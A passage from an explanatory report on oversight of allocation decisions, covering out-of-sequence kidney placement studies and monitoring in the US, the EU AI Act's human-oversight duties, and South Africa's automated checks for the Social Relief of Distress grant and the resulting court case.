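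### Does skipping rescue organs?

*Fixing a Mismatch* defends skipping as a way to save organs, arguing that surgeons would rather transplant an older kidney locally and quickly than wait for distant hospitals to refuse it. Liyanage and colleagues found that a third of the kidneys placed out of sequence had first been declined at least 100 times, so some were hard to place, but the other two-thirds had fewer refusals.

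Against this defence, OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* reports that the share of unused organs has risen along with the practice. This is only weak evidence, because organizations may have started to recover more poor-quality organs, which would increase both. Henson and colleagues found that procurement organizations that skipped patients more often for livers did not get more organs from their donors. This is a slightly better test, but organizations with more difficult donors may also skip more, which would hide a benefit.

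The health department also told the network that procurement organizations can't use the rule on wasted organs to make offers out of sequence. The rule lets a transplant hospital redirect an organ that would otherwise be wasted. So procurement organizations would need a different legal basis for out-of-sequence offers, even if those offers saved organs.

In the most informative study, *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*, Yu, Husain and colleagues (2026) found 4,313 donors between 2020 and 2024 who had one kidney placed in the normal order and the other out of sequence. Because each pair came from the same donor, differences in donor age or health can't explain why only one kidney was placed out of sequence.

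| | Normal order | Out of sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Median position of the recipient on the list | 9 | 462 |
| Median hours the kidney spent on ice | 19.4 | 24.1 |
| Recipients with private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| Recipients transplanted before needing dialysis | 10.2% | 17.1% |
| Median years on dialysis, among the others | 4.7 | 2.7 |

Staff also began bypassing people on the list earlier over time. In 2020 they typically reached position 393 before first bypassing someone for the second kidney, but by 2024 they reached only position 28. If the aim was to find a hospital willing to take a kidney from that donor, the obvious choice was the one that had just accepted the first, but only 14% of the second kidneys went there. The second kidneys generally travelled further and spent longer on ice, so bypassing the list doesn't seem to have saved time.

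Yu and colleagues found no significant difference in survival. After adjustment, the death rate was 16% lower among recipients of the out-of-sequence kidneys, with a 95% range from 30% lower to 2% higher. This is reassuring for those recipients, but the comparison leaves out the patients they overtook, who were disadvantaged.

The study's design favours the critics. It compares two kidneys from the same donor, one of them placed in the normal way, so it excludes donors whose kidneys were both hard to place. It leaves out 5,490 kidneys from donors with both placed out of sequence. The data also don't show when only one of a donor's kidneys was damaged. Such differences may matter, because 58% of the out-of-sequence kidneys were right kidneys, which have a shorter vein and can be harder to transplant. If the choice had nothing to do with the organ, the figure should be close to 50%. The study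 also includes only transplanted kidneys, so it can't measure how many kidneys skipping saved.

The results make it unlikely that rescue explains most of the growth in skipping, but it may still work in some cases. Better records of why kidneys leave the normal order would help. Parajuli, Leverson and colleagues (2026), in *Recipient Selection and Outcomes After Out‐of‐Sequence Kidney Allocation*, had no standardized data on the reasons and studied only one hospital, in Wisconsin.

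### The fall after monitoring tightened

In August 2025 the government launched a public dashboard of skipped patients. HRSA's *HHS Expands Oversight of Organ Transplant System with New Surveillance Tool* says it lets patients, doctors and researchers help find patterns. The agency also began sending the network monthly compliance reports on all 55 procurement organizations. HRSA's *Sample OPO Allocation Compliance Report* shows how often an organization skips patients, which hospitals benefit, how early on the list the skipping starts and how many organs go unused.

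The share of out-of-sequence allocations had already fallen to 15.2% in June 2025, before the dashboard appeared but after the press and regulators had started paying attention. The New York Times, quoted by the blogger aritang in *Good news for the weekend?*, later put the rate at about 9% in recent months. At 2024's volume, if the rate fell from 19% to 9%, about 4,100 fewer transplants a year would bypass someone.

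Scrutiny is the most likely cause, since nothing else suggests that organs suddenly became much easier to place. But some of the fall may come from how offers are recorded. Yu and colleagues warn that the open offers described earlier can appear in the data as refusals instead of skipped patients. An organization under pressure to improve its figures could use open offers more often.

If skipping had been saving many organs from going unused, the share of recovered organs that went unused should have risen as skipping fell. Total transplants don't show this reliably, because the supply of organs changed too. Axios' *Kidney donations dip amid transplant scrutiny* (2026) reports that the number of deceased kidney donors fell from 15,937 in 2024 to 15,274 in 2025. Thousands of people had left donor registries after news reports, including some about attempts to remove organs from patients who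 still showed signs of life. An operator should therefore compare how often organs of similar quality went unused before and after the change.

Adler says few people dispute the need for some kind of rescue route. The network is developing a formal one for kidneys, with set entry criteria and time limits for decisions. At its January meeting, the OPTN board also discussed letting several hospitals assess an organ at once, while still giving it to the highest-ranked patient among those who accept. This would save much of the time that skipping is supposed to save, without letting staff choose the recipient. It would also make any remaining departures from the list easier to investigate, because staff would have fewer legitimate reasons for them.

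### What European law asks

Lawmakers have mostly worried about people who override too little. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, which include many used to decide on public benefits, school admissions, jobs and loans, so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. Article 26 requires the operator to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

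These requirements are sensible, but the law sets no minimum detection rate for reviewers and no limit on their caseload. The hurried reviewers in the earlier example might have the right training and a working stop button and still make almost no net improvement. Being aware of automation bias doesn't remove it. Technical standards and the courts will determine whether "effectively" means that operators must test their reviewers.

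The duties for the high-risk uses listed in the Act were due to apply in August 2026. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

European data protection law gives people some protection from decisions made solely by software. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A company therefore can't avoid the rule just by having an employee sign the refusal.

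### The South African grant case

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant is an example of a system in which an appeal can't correct the original error. Introduced in 2020, the grant pays R370 (about $23) a month to people with almost no income. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) explains that regulations from April 2022 allowed only online applications and often treated the results of automated checks as final. The software searched government databases and bank accounts for other income, and it could count any deposit as income, including a loan or money held for someone else.

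The number of recipients fell from 16 million to 5.6 million by 2022. Some of the fall may reflect stricter income limits rather than faulty checks. About 8 million people now receive the grant.

Two civil society groups, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, took the government to court. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports their claims that a third of the database results wrongly excluded people and that officials rejected 99% of appeals. Both figures come from one side of the lawsuit. But if a third of appeals came from wrongly excluded people and only 1% of all appeals succeeded, the process could have corrected at most about 3% of those errors.

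In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria found several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorized the automated bank and database checks. It ordered the government to accept applications in person and to raise the grant and the income limit over time. Fasken's *Breaking barriers high court declares SRD grant rules unconstitutional* (2025) adds that rejected applicants must be able to submit new evidence when they appeal. This may be the most useful part of the ruling for other operators. A reviewer who sees only a deposit that the software wrongly counted as income will probably make the same mistake. A letter showing that the deposit was a loan gives the reviewer a reason to reverse the rejection.

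The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The Treasury warned that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year (Damons, 2026, *South Africa*). The judges asked whether people too poor to buy a phone should have to apply online, and whether the government's kiosks and other help were enough.

The cost is a serious objection to raising the grant and the income limit, but a weaker defence of inaccurate checks. If the government can't afford to pay everyone who qualifies, it can openly set a lower income limit that courts and voters can judge, whereas a faulty check saves money by refusing people who meet the government's own rules.

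The court had still not ruled by 25 November 2026, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). The government has extended the grant to March 2028. It designed its plan for a permanent replacement around the disputed rules, so it has put that plan on hold until the judgment.
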